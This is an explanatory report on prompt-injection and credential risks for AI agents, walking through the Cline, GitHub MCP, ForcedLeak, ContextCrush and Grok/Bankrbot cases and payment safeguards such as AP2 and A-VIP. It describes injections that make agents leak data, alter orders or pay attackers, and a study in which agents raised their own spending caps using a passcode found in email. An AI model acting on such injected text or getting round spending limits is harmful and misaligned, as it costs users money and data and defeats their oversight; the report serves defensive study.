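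This count assumes that everything shares one context and that the agent can carry data from any store to any channel. It doesn't measure how likely each path is to work, and it leaves out attacks that change something without leaking data. For example, if the agent gets a payment tool, each of the 5 sources has a direct path to a false payment that doesn't involve a private store.

Repeated attempts also add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

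1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker could send 100 tickets in an afternoon. If each one independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that nobody intervenes. But an attack that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, which lowers the overall chance of success. This may be why even 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 didn't guarantee success.

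Attackers succeed more often when they learn from their failures and adapt. According to Willison's summary of *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. But refining an attack produces failures along the way, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of it.

The 1% rate is an illustration, and the real rate may be much higher for a well-written attack. Mellafe Zuvic cites a benchmark in which the injection presented a dangerous action as necessary for the user's task. On average, 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time and 12 cheaper models 60.3% of the time. Rates varied widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it. For a model at the flagship average, ten independent injections would have about an 88% chance of causing it to attempt the action at least once.

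The possible loss can vary far more than the success rate. If the bookkeeping agent draws on a $50,000 account, it could lose the full balance over the 100 attempts, whereas a firm $200 limit on its total spending during those attempts would cap the loss at $200.

| Amount the agent can spend | Loss if an attack succeeds | Expected loss over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | About $31,700 |
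| $200 | $200 | About $127 |

These figures assume that the first successful attack takes all the money available and that the company recovers none of it. The limit must also apply to total payments, because with only a per-payment limit, a compromised agent could empty the account in 250 payments.

The $200 limit reduces the expected loss by a factor of 250 without making the model harder to fool. To get the same reduction through better training alone, the developer would have to cut the attack success rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 39,000. But a spending limit doesn't prevent data theft, and a leaked accounting password could cost the company far more than $200.

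### How common the combinations are

Some popular agents are designed with all three parts of the trifecta. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, cites the personal agent OpenClaw, which reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks in late 2025.

Estimates for MCP servers differ widely. Noma Security, which sells agent security products, analysed hundreds of popular servers and skills in 2026. Help Net Security reports that half of the servers able to communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data in the same toolset. Security Boulevard reports from the same analysis that 76% of the servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities, and that 60% of servers and 57% of skills could change state or data.

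Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, found far fewer complete combinations. They examined 1,360 public servers with 12,230 tools, looking for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. They found at least one such tool on 370 servers (27.2%), but all three capabilities on only two. Those two are about 2% of the 96 servers that could send data out, compared with Noma's 50%.

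The two studies used different samples and definitions. Noma looked at popular servers and those that organisations had deployed. It has a commercial interest in showing that they are risky. Zhao and colleagues counted a capability only if they could confirm it in a working test. Their first pass, based mainly on tool descriptions, identified 5,666 potentially risky tools, but they confirmed only 1,062. They may have missed some, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain and others wouldn't run reliably.

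Even if the lower estimate is right, connecting several servers is risky. Zhao and colleagues built ten sets of three tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. With automatic execution switched on, they asked the coding agent Cursor to fetch text containing an injection. Nine of the ten sets leaked private data at least once in ten trials, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials. The set that never leaked combined a web scraper, a project-planning tool and a tool for naming music collections, which the agent had little reason to use together.

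The model still made a large difference. In a separate test of one combination across five applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data at least once with every application and injection style that the researchers tried on them.

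## Credentials: theft, misuse and isolation

The bookkeeping agent depends on two credentials. It can read the accounting password in the secrets file. It can use the payment credential but not read it, because that credential stays inside the payment tool. An injected instruction can get the agent to reveal the password, which the attacker then uses from another computer. It can also get the agent to pay the attacker, even though the attacker never sees the payment credential.

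An attacker who steals a credential no longer needs the agent, and can do anything the credential allows until someone changes it, including things the agent's own tools can't do. An attacker who instead tricks the agent into misusing the credential is limited to the calls the agent can make, and usually loses access when the session ends. But software that looks for leaked credentials won't detect this misuse, because the credential hasn't leaked.

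### Where agents come across secrets

Many programs receive their keys as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent that can run shell commands can usually read the variables its host passed to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers that run on the user's machine should take their credentials from the environment. Developers also keep keys in configuration files, such as the Cursor settings file that Invariant Labs' addition tool got the agent to read.

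An agent that controls a browser can have the user's access to a site without seeing the password. If the user has already signed in, the browser attaches proof of the sign-in to every request to that site, including those the agent makes.

The client of a remote MCP server holds an access token for that server, and the server may hold more tokens for the services it connects to. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers can steal tokens from the client's storage or from the server's cache and logs, and that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate.

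Cloud computers can also get credentials from a special internal address. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a hostile server can direct a client to that address while the client looks up how to sign in. The client, not the model, fetches the address, so training the model to resist injections doesn't prevent this attack.

MCP access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the agent's session has been closed. Some clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived secret for obtaining new access tokens. An attacker who steals both may keep access after the original access token expires.

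### Four cases

One of the four cases below was a real attack. Security researchers found and reported the other three.

| Case | Untrusted text | Authority | Way out | Credential exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 (attack) | Title of a GitHub issue | Shell commands in the project's build system | A shared cache, then the release process | Yes, publishing tokens |
| GitHub MCP, 2025 (demonstration) | Text of a public issue | Access to the user's public and private repositories | A public pull request | No |
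| ForcedLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | A public web form | Access to a customer database | The address of an image | No |
| ContextCrush, 2026 (researchers' finding) | Instructions attached to software documentation | The coding agent's access to files and the network | A service run by the attacker | Potentially, keys in environment files |

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to respond to new issues (bug reports and requests) in Cline's GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The system pasted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so text written by strangers appeared among the developers' instructions. Training a model to distrust tool output wouldn't have addressed this, because the title was part of the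 prompt.

*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes a title that imitated an error message and told the agent to install a helper package. The agent installed the package in every test on a copy of the repository. The package could run its own code during installation, before the model could inspect it.

The agent's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed was a key for Claude. These limits didn't contain the attack, because all of the project's automated jobs shared a cache. Code running in the agent's job could replace legitimate files in the cache with altered ones. A nightly job that held the tokens for publishing test versions of Cline would then load the altered files. Those tokens could also publish full releases, because the registries didn't have separate permissions for the two.

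Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer to several follow-ups. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Someone else had probably exploited it by then. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traced the attack to an issue opened on 28 January, whose title was adapted from Khan's public test repository. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly job a few days later and considered the agent the most obvious entry point, though he couldn't confirm it.

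Cline then replaced its publishing tokens. According to *Post-mortem*, which Rizwan (2026) wrote on Cline's behalf, the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. npm's management page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. Khan forwarded an anonymous warning that stolen tokens still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

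On 17 February, 20 days after the malicious issue, someone used the npm token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the OpenClaw agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, but the same token could have been used to publish malware.

Cline has since removed the issue-reading agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and given up long-lived npm tokens. npm now verifies the identity of GitHub's build system for each release. Cline also tests that revoked credentials have stopped working, rather than relying on a management page. Adding a safer publishing method does little good if the old credential still works. According to Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, the project already had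 a trusted publishing process, and the attacker apparently got around it with the long-lived token.

### Leaks without a stolen credential

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs planted an injection in an issue on a public repository. The repository's owner, a test user, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the injection, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

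The attack worked without the attacker ever obtaining the owner's GitHub token. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix this by changing its server, because the server worked as intended. The company proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells software for enforcing such rules. This limit would have stopped the demonstration when the agent tried to open a private repository. But it would also prevent legitimate work across repositories, and a rule that covers only GitHub calls wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a private repository's contents. *Exfil through an approved tool* found no response from GitHub, and a later report that reproduced the problem went unanswered.

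Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes a similar attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The researchers put their instructions in the description field of a form for potential customers. That field accepted 42,000 characters, while the others accepted at most 80. An employee then made an ordinary request, asking the agent to check the new contact and answer their questions. The agent also looked up other contacts' email addresses and added them to an image URL. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

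Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce has since recovered the domain. It also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output on 8 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company describing this as protection for cases where an injection has already succeeded. The change blocks one way to send data out, but a planted instruction could still influence what the agent does inside Salesforce.

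### ContextCrush and the documentation server

Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has more than 8 million npm downloads. Its Custom Rules feature let a library's maintainers add instructions for AI agents, and the server delivered those instructions through the same trusted channel as the documentation.

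Noma's researchers found that the server didn't sanitise these instructions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an attacker could use them to get an agent to send credentials from environment files to an outside service. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* adds that the agent could delete files.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck rated the potential damage as none for Context7 itself and high for the systems connected to it. For a user, the flaw could be anywhere from harmless to serious, depending on what the coding agent can reach.

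The advisories cover Context7 up to version 2.1.2. Cleaning the text on the server is worthwhile, but a filter can't remove every instruction, because maintainers' rules, like skills, are supposed to contain them. Users can also protect themselves by limiting which files the agent can read and where it can send data.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Most of the available controls work better against theft than against misuse.

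| Control | Effect on theft | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit what a stolen token can do | Limit what the agent can do |
| Short lifetime | Limits how long a stolen token works | Little, since the agent can get a new token |
| Binding to one server | Stops use of the token at other servers | None |
| Secret broker | Keeps the secret out of the agent's reach | None, unless the broker also checks the request |
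| File-system sandbox | Protects secrets outside the permitted folders | Limits which files the agent can change |
| Network allow-list | Blocks unapproved destinations | Blocks leaks to unapproved destinations, but not harmful calls to approved ones |

A token's permissions are called scopes. Under MCP's rules, a server that receives a request without a token should reply with the scopes it requires, and the client should ask for only those. If an agent with permission to read files later tries to change one, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token.

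Under this procedure, an agent's access starts narrow but grows, because the Model Context Protocol advises clients to include earlier scopes in each new request so that they don't lose access they still need. An agent that needed to change one file may therefore keep that permission for the rest of its work. A cautious host could discard the broader token as soon as the task that required it is done.

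Limiting a token's scope helps only if the limit addresses the actual danger. A GitHub token that covered only the public repository would have prevented the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated. A read-only token for all repositories would still have let the agent read private data into its context. At Cline, the nightly publishing tokens looked separate from the production ones but gave the same access. Khan recommends publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that a stolen test token can't affect the main product.

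A short token lifetime helps when an attacker waits before using a stolen token. If Cline's npm token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless by 17 February. But code running inside the release job could have used even a one-hour token immediately. Cline's new publishing method has the same weakness, so keeping untrusted files out of the release job is just as important.

The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't set a maximum lifetime. It requires authorization servers, which issue the tokens, to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a permanent secret, such as desktop applications. A stolen refresh token then stops working once the real client exchanges it for a new one.

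### Tokens bound to one server

MCP also requires each token to be valid for only one server. If the bookkeeping agent connects to a remote accounting server, the process works as follows:

1. The client contacts the accounting server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client how to find its authorization server.
2. The client opens the manager's browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the accounting server as the place where it will use the token.
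3. The manager approves the request, and the browser returns a temporary code to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It names the accounting server again and proves that it started the process.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the accounting server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it.

If the office's currency converter also required a token and turned out to be hostile, its operator could try that token on the accounting server, which should reject it. For a similar reason, MCP forbids servers from forwarding a client's token to the services behind them. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who compromised one could use it at the others, and their logs might attribute the requests to the wrong party.

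Binding a token to a server limits where it can be used but not who can use it, so someone who steals the accounting token can still use it at the accounting server. Binding also doesn't stop misuse, because an agent following an injected instruction sends the right token to the right server.

MCP's authorization rules also leave gaps, because authorization is optional, the procedure doesn't apply to servers that run locally, and the binding works only if the authorization server supports it. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls the July 2026 version of the protocol a decisive hardening of these rules. For example, if an authorization server identifies itself in its reply, the client must now check that this is the server it meant to use. This makes it harder for a hostile authorization server to collect codes that an honest one issued.

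### Secret brokers

A secret broker is a program that stores credentials outside the agent's reach. The agent writes a request without a credential, and the broker checks the destination, adds the right credential and sends the request on. It then removes any trace of the credential from the response before the agent sees it.

A remote MCP connection already works partly like this. The model writes only a tool's name and arguments, and the client attaches the token, so the token doesn't need to appear in the model's context. An agent with shell access may still be able to find it in the client's files.

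If the manager moved the accounting password from the secrets file to a broker, a malicious support ticket could no longer make the agent copy the password into a payment reference. The false refund would still work, because it requires only a permitted call to the payment tool. The GitHub demonstration shows the same limit, since the attacker got the private data without obtaining the token.

A broker needs a fixed list of which credential goes to which service. If it added the accounting password to any request the agent made, an attacker could get the password by having the agent send a request to the attacker's server. The broker also has to run where the agent can't read its files or memory. At Cline, the Claude key was in the environment of the job that ran the agent's shell commands, so a malicious package could read it without going through the model.

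A broker can also limit misuse if it checks more than the destination. It could allow the agent to read accounts but not change them, or compare a payee's account number with an approved list, as in Mellafe Zuvic's test. The broker then controls which actions are authorised as well as keeping the credential secret.

### File-system sandboxes

A file-system sandbox restricts which files a program can open. The operating system enforces the restriction, so it holds even if the model follows an injected instruction. A sandbox that excluded the user's SSH keys would have stopped the agent from reading them in Invariant Labs' and Kosman's demonstrations.

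The restriction has to cover every program the agent starts, including installation scripts, as well as local MCP servers, which may have direct access to the user's system, according to the Model Context Protocol. Sandboxing the agent but not its file server would still let the agent request the same files through the server.

Secrets inside the permitted folders remain exposed. Developers often keep environment files in the project folder, where a coding agent needs to work, and ContextCrush put these files at risk. A developer can move the secrets to a broker or exclude the files from the sandbox. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from deleting project files it is allowed to change, so the developer needs backups the agent can't reach.

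Cline's issue-reading agent ran in a temporary environment and had no permission to change the project's code, but it could still affect the release job through the shared cache. Isolating an agent therefore requires considering what it can write as well as read, and whether a program with more permissions will later use what it wrote.

There are few measurements of how much isolation helps. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks much better in a constrained coding environment than in a graphical interface, but the two settings differed in their tasks as well as their restrictions, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a sandbox alone.

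### Lists of permitted network destinations

With a network allow-list, the operator routes all of the agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy that blocks every destination not on the list. Unlike a filter that tries to recognise malicious text, the proxy checks only where a request is going, not why the agent is making it. Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove.

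There is some evidence that network restrictions work, since they stopped Schmotz and colleagues' backup script in Claude's web interface. Their workaround was a link for the user to click, which a proxy couldn't stop because the user's own browser would make the request. So the host also has to control links and images in the agent's answers, as Salesforce now does.

One untrustworthy entry can make the whole list unsafe. Salesforce forgot to renew one domain, but the list that Noma published also permitted images from any address under amazonaws.com, part of Amazon's cloud service, and from the image host Cloudinary. Other people can store files on both services. Approving an entire hosting service can therefore mean approving everyone who uses it, and an attacker may be able to receive stolen data there without buying an expired domain.

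Attackers can steal data through sites that the agent needs to reach. An agent that manages code on GitHub must be able to contact GitHub, and in Invariant Labs' demonstration, the stolen data left through a public pull request there. A proxy that checks only the domain can't distinguish such a leak from ordinary work. Another program would have to check which repository the agent is writing to and whether outsiders can read it.

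Operators should also block internal addresses that the agent doesn't need. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for clients that run on servers, because a hostile MCP server could otherwise direct them to the address that issues cloud credentials. It advises against writing custom checks for these addresses, since attackers can disguise an address in ways these checks often miss.

For the bookkeeping agent, an allowlist containing only the accounting and payment services would block direct uploads to an attacker's server, but data could still leak through the payment reference because the payment service is on the list.

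## Payment tools, signed mandates and spending limits

Neither a secret broker nor a network allow-list can stop the bookkeeping agent from paying the wrong person, because the agent has to use the payment credential and reach the payment service to do its job. The remaining controls limit how much the agent can spend and whom it can pay, or require proof that the user approved the purchase.

Payments need such controls because a fraudulent payment gives the attacker money immediately, whereas a stolen password still has to be used before its owner changes it. Whether the victim can recover the money depends on the payment method. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card. On a public blockchain, there is no bank to reverse the transfer, so the victim usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

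A wrong payment can also be hard to notice. If the agent pays a real shop $199 for a printer, the records look the same whether the office needed that printer or a false product description led the agent to choose it.

### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

On 4 May 2026, a payment bot called Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from a wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The recipient was an attacker who had never held the wallet's private key.

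Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok has an X account, so it had a wallet too, although nobody at its developer, xAI, managed it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from public posts:

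1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which gave it wider permission to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code for Grok to translate.
3. Grok posted the translation publicly. It was an instruction, addressed to Bankrbot, to send the tokens to the attacker.
4. Bankrbot treated the post as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

The attacker later deleted the original message, so its exact wording is uncertain. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the membership token already in the wallet, but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker sent it to Grok as a gift. If the attacker did send it, a stranger could expand what the wallet was allowed to do without its owner's consent, which is a serious flaw even without prompt injection.

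Translating Morse code is harmless, and Grok had no reason to see its answer as a payment. The damage occurred because Bankrbot treated anything Grok's account posted as what the account's owner wanted. Bankrbot took orders only from account holders, and Grok could not move money itself, but Grok read strangers' text, so connecting the two let strangers move money through Grok's posts.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto valued the tokens at about $174,000 at the time, and the attacker sold them quickly. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing the token's community disputes the suggestion that this was a goodwill gesture, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after members had obtained his personal details.

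To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block, and account owners can now stop Bankr from acting on replies on X. Blocking Grok doesn't prevent attacks through other automated accounts that repeat strangers' text. A list of approved recipients, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the transfer no matter who wrote the command.

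### Agents that raised their own spending caps

A spending cap reduces the expected loss only if the agent can't change it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Cornell Tech and Yale in *I-HITL*, using wallets from Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. Users can limit what an agent spends from these wallets, and changing a limit requires entering a one-time passcode that Circle emails to the account owner.

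The researchers gave an agent access to the wallet, a web browser and the user's email. Many personal agents have a similar combination of tools. The wallet held 10 USDC, with a spending cap of 0.01 USDC per transaction and per day. The system prompt told the agent to follow only the user's instructions and to treat emails as data. Neither the prompt nor the task mentioned the cap or how to change it.

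They ran ten models through three tests, 20 times each.

| User's request | Attacker's emails | Models that raised the cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | None | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the same invoices | Encouraged the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Posed as the user and asked for a payment of 0.02 USDC | 5 of 10, which also paid the attacker |

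The nine-in-ten result that leads PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) came from agents that nobody had tricked, although the headline suggests that attackers caused it. The daily cap let the agents pay only one invoice, so they requested a higher cap, found the passcode in the inbox and entered it. The instruction to treat emails as data didn't prevent this, because the agents used the passcode as data.

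Nine in ten is the share of models that raised the cap at least once in 20 runs, and how often they did so varied widely. The size of the cap may also have affected the results, because a cap of one cent looks like a mistake or a test. A model might be more careful with a cap of $200. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never raised the cap in the first test. It paid what it could and told the user about the remaining invoices, which is what the manager would want from the bookkeeping agent.

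The encouraging email in the second test had no clear effect overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when the email was present, because they identified it as a likely injection and acted more cautiously throughout the task.

The third test is the most alarming because the user hadn't asked the agent to pay anyone. Qwen and DeepSeek models often complied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once. The GPT and Claude models and the newer Gemini model largely resisted. The researchers had refined the emails to work on as many models as possible, so an attacker who knew which model the victim used might do better, and sending such emails widely would cost very little.

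Circle now warns against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the passcodes. Following this advice would have prevented all of these results, though an agent with a browser or a command line might still get into the inbox.

Breckenridge and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If every message between a person and a payment service passes through a computer that the agent has taken over, the service can't tell whether the person or the agent approved a change, because the agent can see everything the person sees and send anything the person could send. A secure approval therefore needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate phone. The service must also be able to verify that the approval came from that device. The researchers find that common authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't allow this. Their prototype, Countersign, uses a phone's built-in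 security hardware and requires a button press or a fingerprint. It can establish that a person approved a change, but not that they read it.

### One purchase under AP2

A spending cap limits the total but doesn't record what the user wanted. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to give each party to a purchase proof of what the user authorised. It does this through mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, the new version added support for purchases made while the user is away.

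Version 0.2 also changed the mandates' names, and much of the research still uses the old ones. They correspond roughly as follows.

| Original name | Name in version 0.2 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open checkout mandate and open payment mandate | The limits within which the agent may buy and pay |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | The exact goods and price in one purchase |
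| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | The exact amount, recipient and payment method |

Suppose the office manager wants a printer for no more than $200 from a particular shop, and won't be available when the agent finds one. With the amounts from the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the steps from AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The manager describes the task. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for the printer and an open payment mandate that allows up to $200 to that shop.
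2. A "trusted surface" shows both drafts to the manager. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. The manager approves the drafts, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. They include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
3. The agent finds a printer for $199. The shop sends a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price.
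4. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code computed from its contents, which prevents anyone from attaching the payment to a different order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the manager's card details. That company checks the signatures, the amount and the recipient, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
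6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks them against its own checkout and the manager's conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the manager is present, open mandates aren't needed. The trusted surface shows the finished order, and the manager approves the closed mandates directly. A shop that isn't sure an order meets the conditions can ask the manager to come back and confirm it.

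AP2 doesn't always require the user's own signature. In one arrangement, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, so the other parties have to trust that the provider showed the user the right terms and obtained consent.

### What the limits cover

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker. The protocol is therefore designed to stop a compromised shopping agent from exceeding the limits the user signed.

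Those limits can cover the amount of a purchase, the permitted recipients and payment methods, and the dates on which the agent may pay. For repeated purchases, they can also cover frequency and total budget. If the bookkeeping agent could pay only under such a mandate, a ticket requesting a refund to a stranger's account would fail because the stranger wouldn't be on the list of recipients. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these checks, so no wording in the ticket can bypass them.

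The protection depends on someone setting sensible limits. The agent drafts the mandate, so an agent that has already read an injection could propose a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, and only an attentive manager would prevent it. The limits are also optional. One of the two sample agents in version 0.2, the one for purchases with the user present, sets none, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied.

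An amount limit applies to each purchase, so an agent that uses one open mandate twice might spend more than the limit in total. AP2 instructs the shopping agent not to sign another purchase under the same mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, but AP2 itself regards that agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider and the payment network may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If neither did, a compromised agent could make two $200 purchases under a $200 limit and spend $400.

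The units are also easy to confuse. AP2 defines the limit on a single purchase in cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50, and its example budget for repeated purchases is 1000.00. If a developer wrote a budget in cents and the checking software read it as dollars, the limit would be 100 times too high.

### Valid signatures on bad decisions

In the printer purchase, the agent chooses a printer after reading text written by sellers, and every check comes after that choice. The signatures show who approved the mandates and that nobody altered them, and the limits keep the purchase within bounds, but neither shows whether the agent chose well.

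Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, demonstrated the problem in January with a shopping agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and followed AP2's original design. In every trial, they asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the instruction, the agent never put an irrelevant product first.

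In another ten trials, the attacker was a dishonest user who tried to get other customers' payment details. Two attempts exposed another customer's data. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 51%, and the experiment covered only one model and one shopping request.

In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) extended this work in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They attacked the unmodified AP2 reference software, version 0.2. In their tests, the user is honest and the attacker is a merchant who can write anything in a product description.

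| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Success rate | What the researchers' defence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup ("Vault Whisper") | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 tests | Blocks it |
| Cart alteration ("Branded Whisper") | Tells the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item | 56% of 50 tests | Blocks it |
| Factual steering ("Selection Whisper") | Makes a false claim that favours a more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 tests | Asks the user to confirm |

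The tests used different models, so these rates don't show which attack is the most dangerous. The figures for credential lookup and cart alteration come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agent, and the figure for factual steering comes from its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, factual steering succeeded only 23.3% of the time.

The researchers also improved the wording of the attacks over three rounds and reported the success rates from the last round. In the first round, credential lookup succeeded 32% of the time and cart alteration 14%. The final rates are reasonable estimates for a merchant who practises on the same model, but too high for one who makes only one attempt.

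The credential lookup revealed descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers, and the protocol's vendor accepted it as a bug of moderate severity. But AP2's mandates couldn't have prevented it, because the agent looks up payment methods before any order exists, when there is no mandate to check.

Factual steering relies on a false statement, like the one in the printing firm's email. A merchant might write in a product description that the cheaper printer has been discontinued and that a more expensive one replaces it. The description contains no instructions for a model to refuse. The agent then recommends the expensive printer, the shop signs a checkout at the advertised price, and every later check succeeds. Even a manager who approves the final order may see nothing wrong, because the order doesn't mention the cheaper printer.

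Models differ widely in how they handle such claims. Factual steering had a success rate of 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 often checked availability with the merchant or suggested another product, which is encouraging because it shows that a model can treat a merchant's claim as something to verify. But AP2's maintainers don't choose which models other companies use, and neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted whether it would resist.

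How the claim reached the model also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant read the same sentence on a web page. A page without the sentence never changed the recommendation. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance, and it suggests that the assistant's protection covered what users typed but not what it fetched.

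### What A-VIP blocks and what it can only flag

Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), mostly leaves the merchant's text alone and checks what the agent does with it.

A-VIP stops the credential lookup by not letting the agent name a customer. The agent supplies only its current session identifier, and the credential provider identifies the customer from it. The agent receives a single-use token tied to that session, order and merchant. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check on the credential provider's server would also prevent the leak, but A-VIP also stops anyone from reusing the token for another purchase.

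To stop cart alteration, A-VIP records the products and prices that the merchant displayed, then compares them with the signed order. It rejects an order that contains an item that wasn't displayed, a changed price, a quantity above what the user requested, or a total that doesn't add up. It also rejects a payment to anyone other than the merchant that displayed the product. These checks compare numbers and identities, so rewording the attack doesn't help, and they blocked no legitimate orders in the tests. They assume that the shopping agent's software records the display accurately, a stronger assumption than AP2 makes about agents.

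AP2's own limits would block some of these attacks if developers used them. When tested on successful attacks against 27 models, a list of permitted recipients rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a limit equal to the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices. The limits missed all 597 orders with an extra item because the total hadn't changed, but A-VIP's comparison with the display catches those.

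None of these checks can detect factual steering. The researchers ran them on 68 orders that the attack had corrupted, and the checks accepted every one. Each order met the checks' criteria because it contained a displayed product at its displayed price. To reject the order, a check would need evidence that the cheaper printer was still in stock, which the signed records don't contain.

A-VIP therefore checks for extra spending by finding the cheapest product that meets the user's request. If the agent has chosen a more expensive one, A-VIP asks the user to confirm. This flagged all 68 corrupted orders, but also 16 of 24 harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice. None of those 16 requests stated a budget, while the other 8 did.

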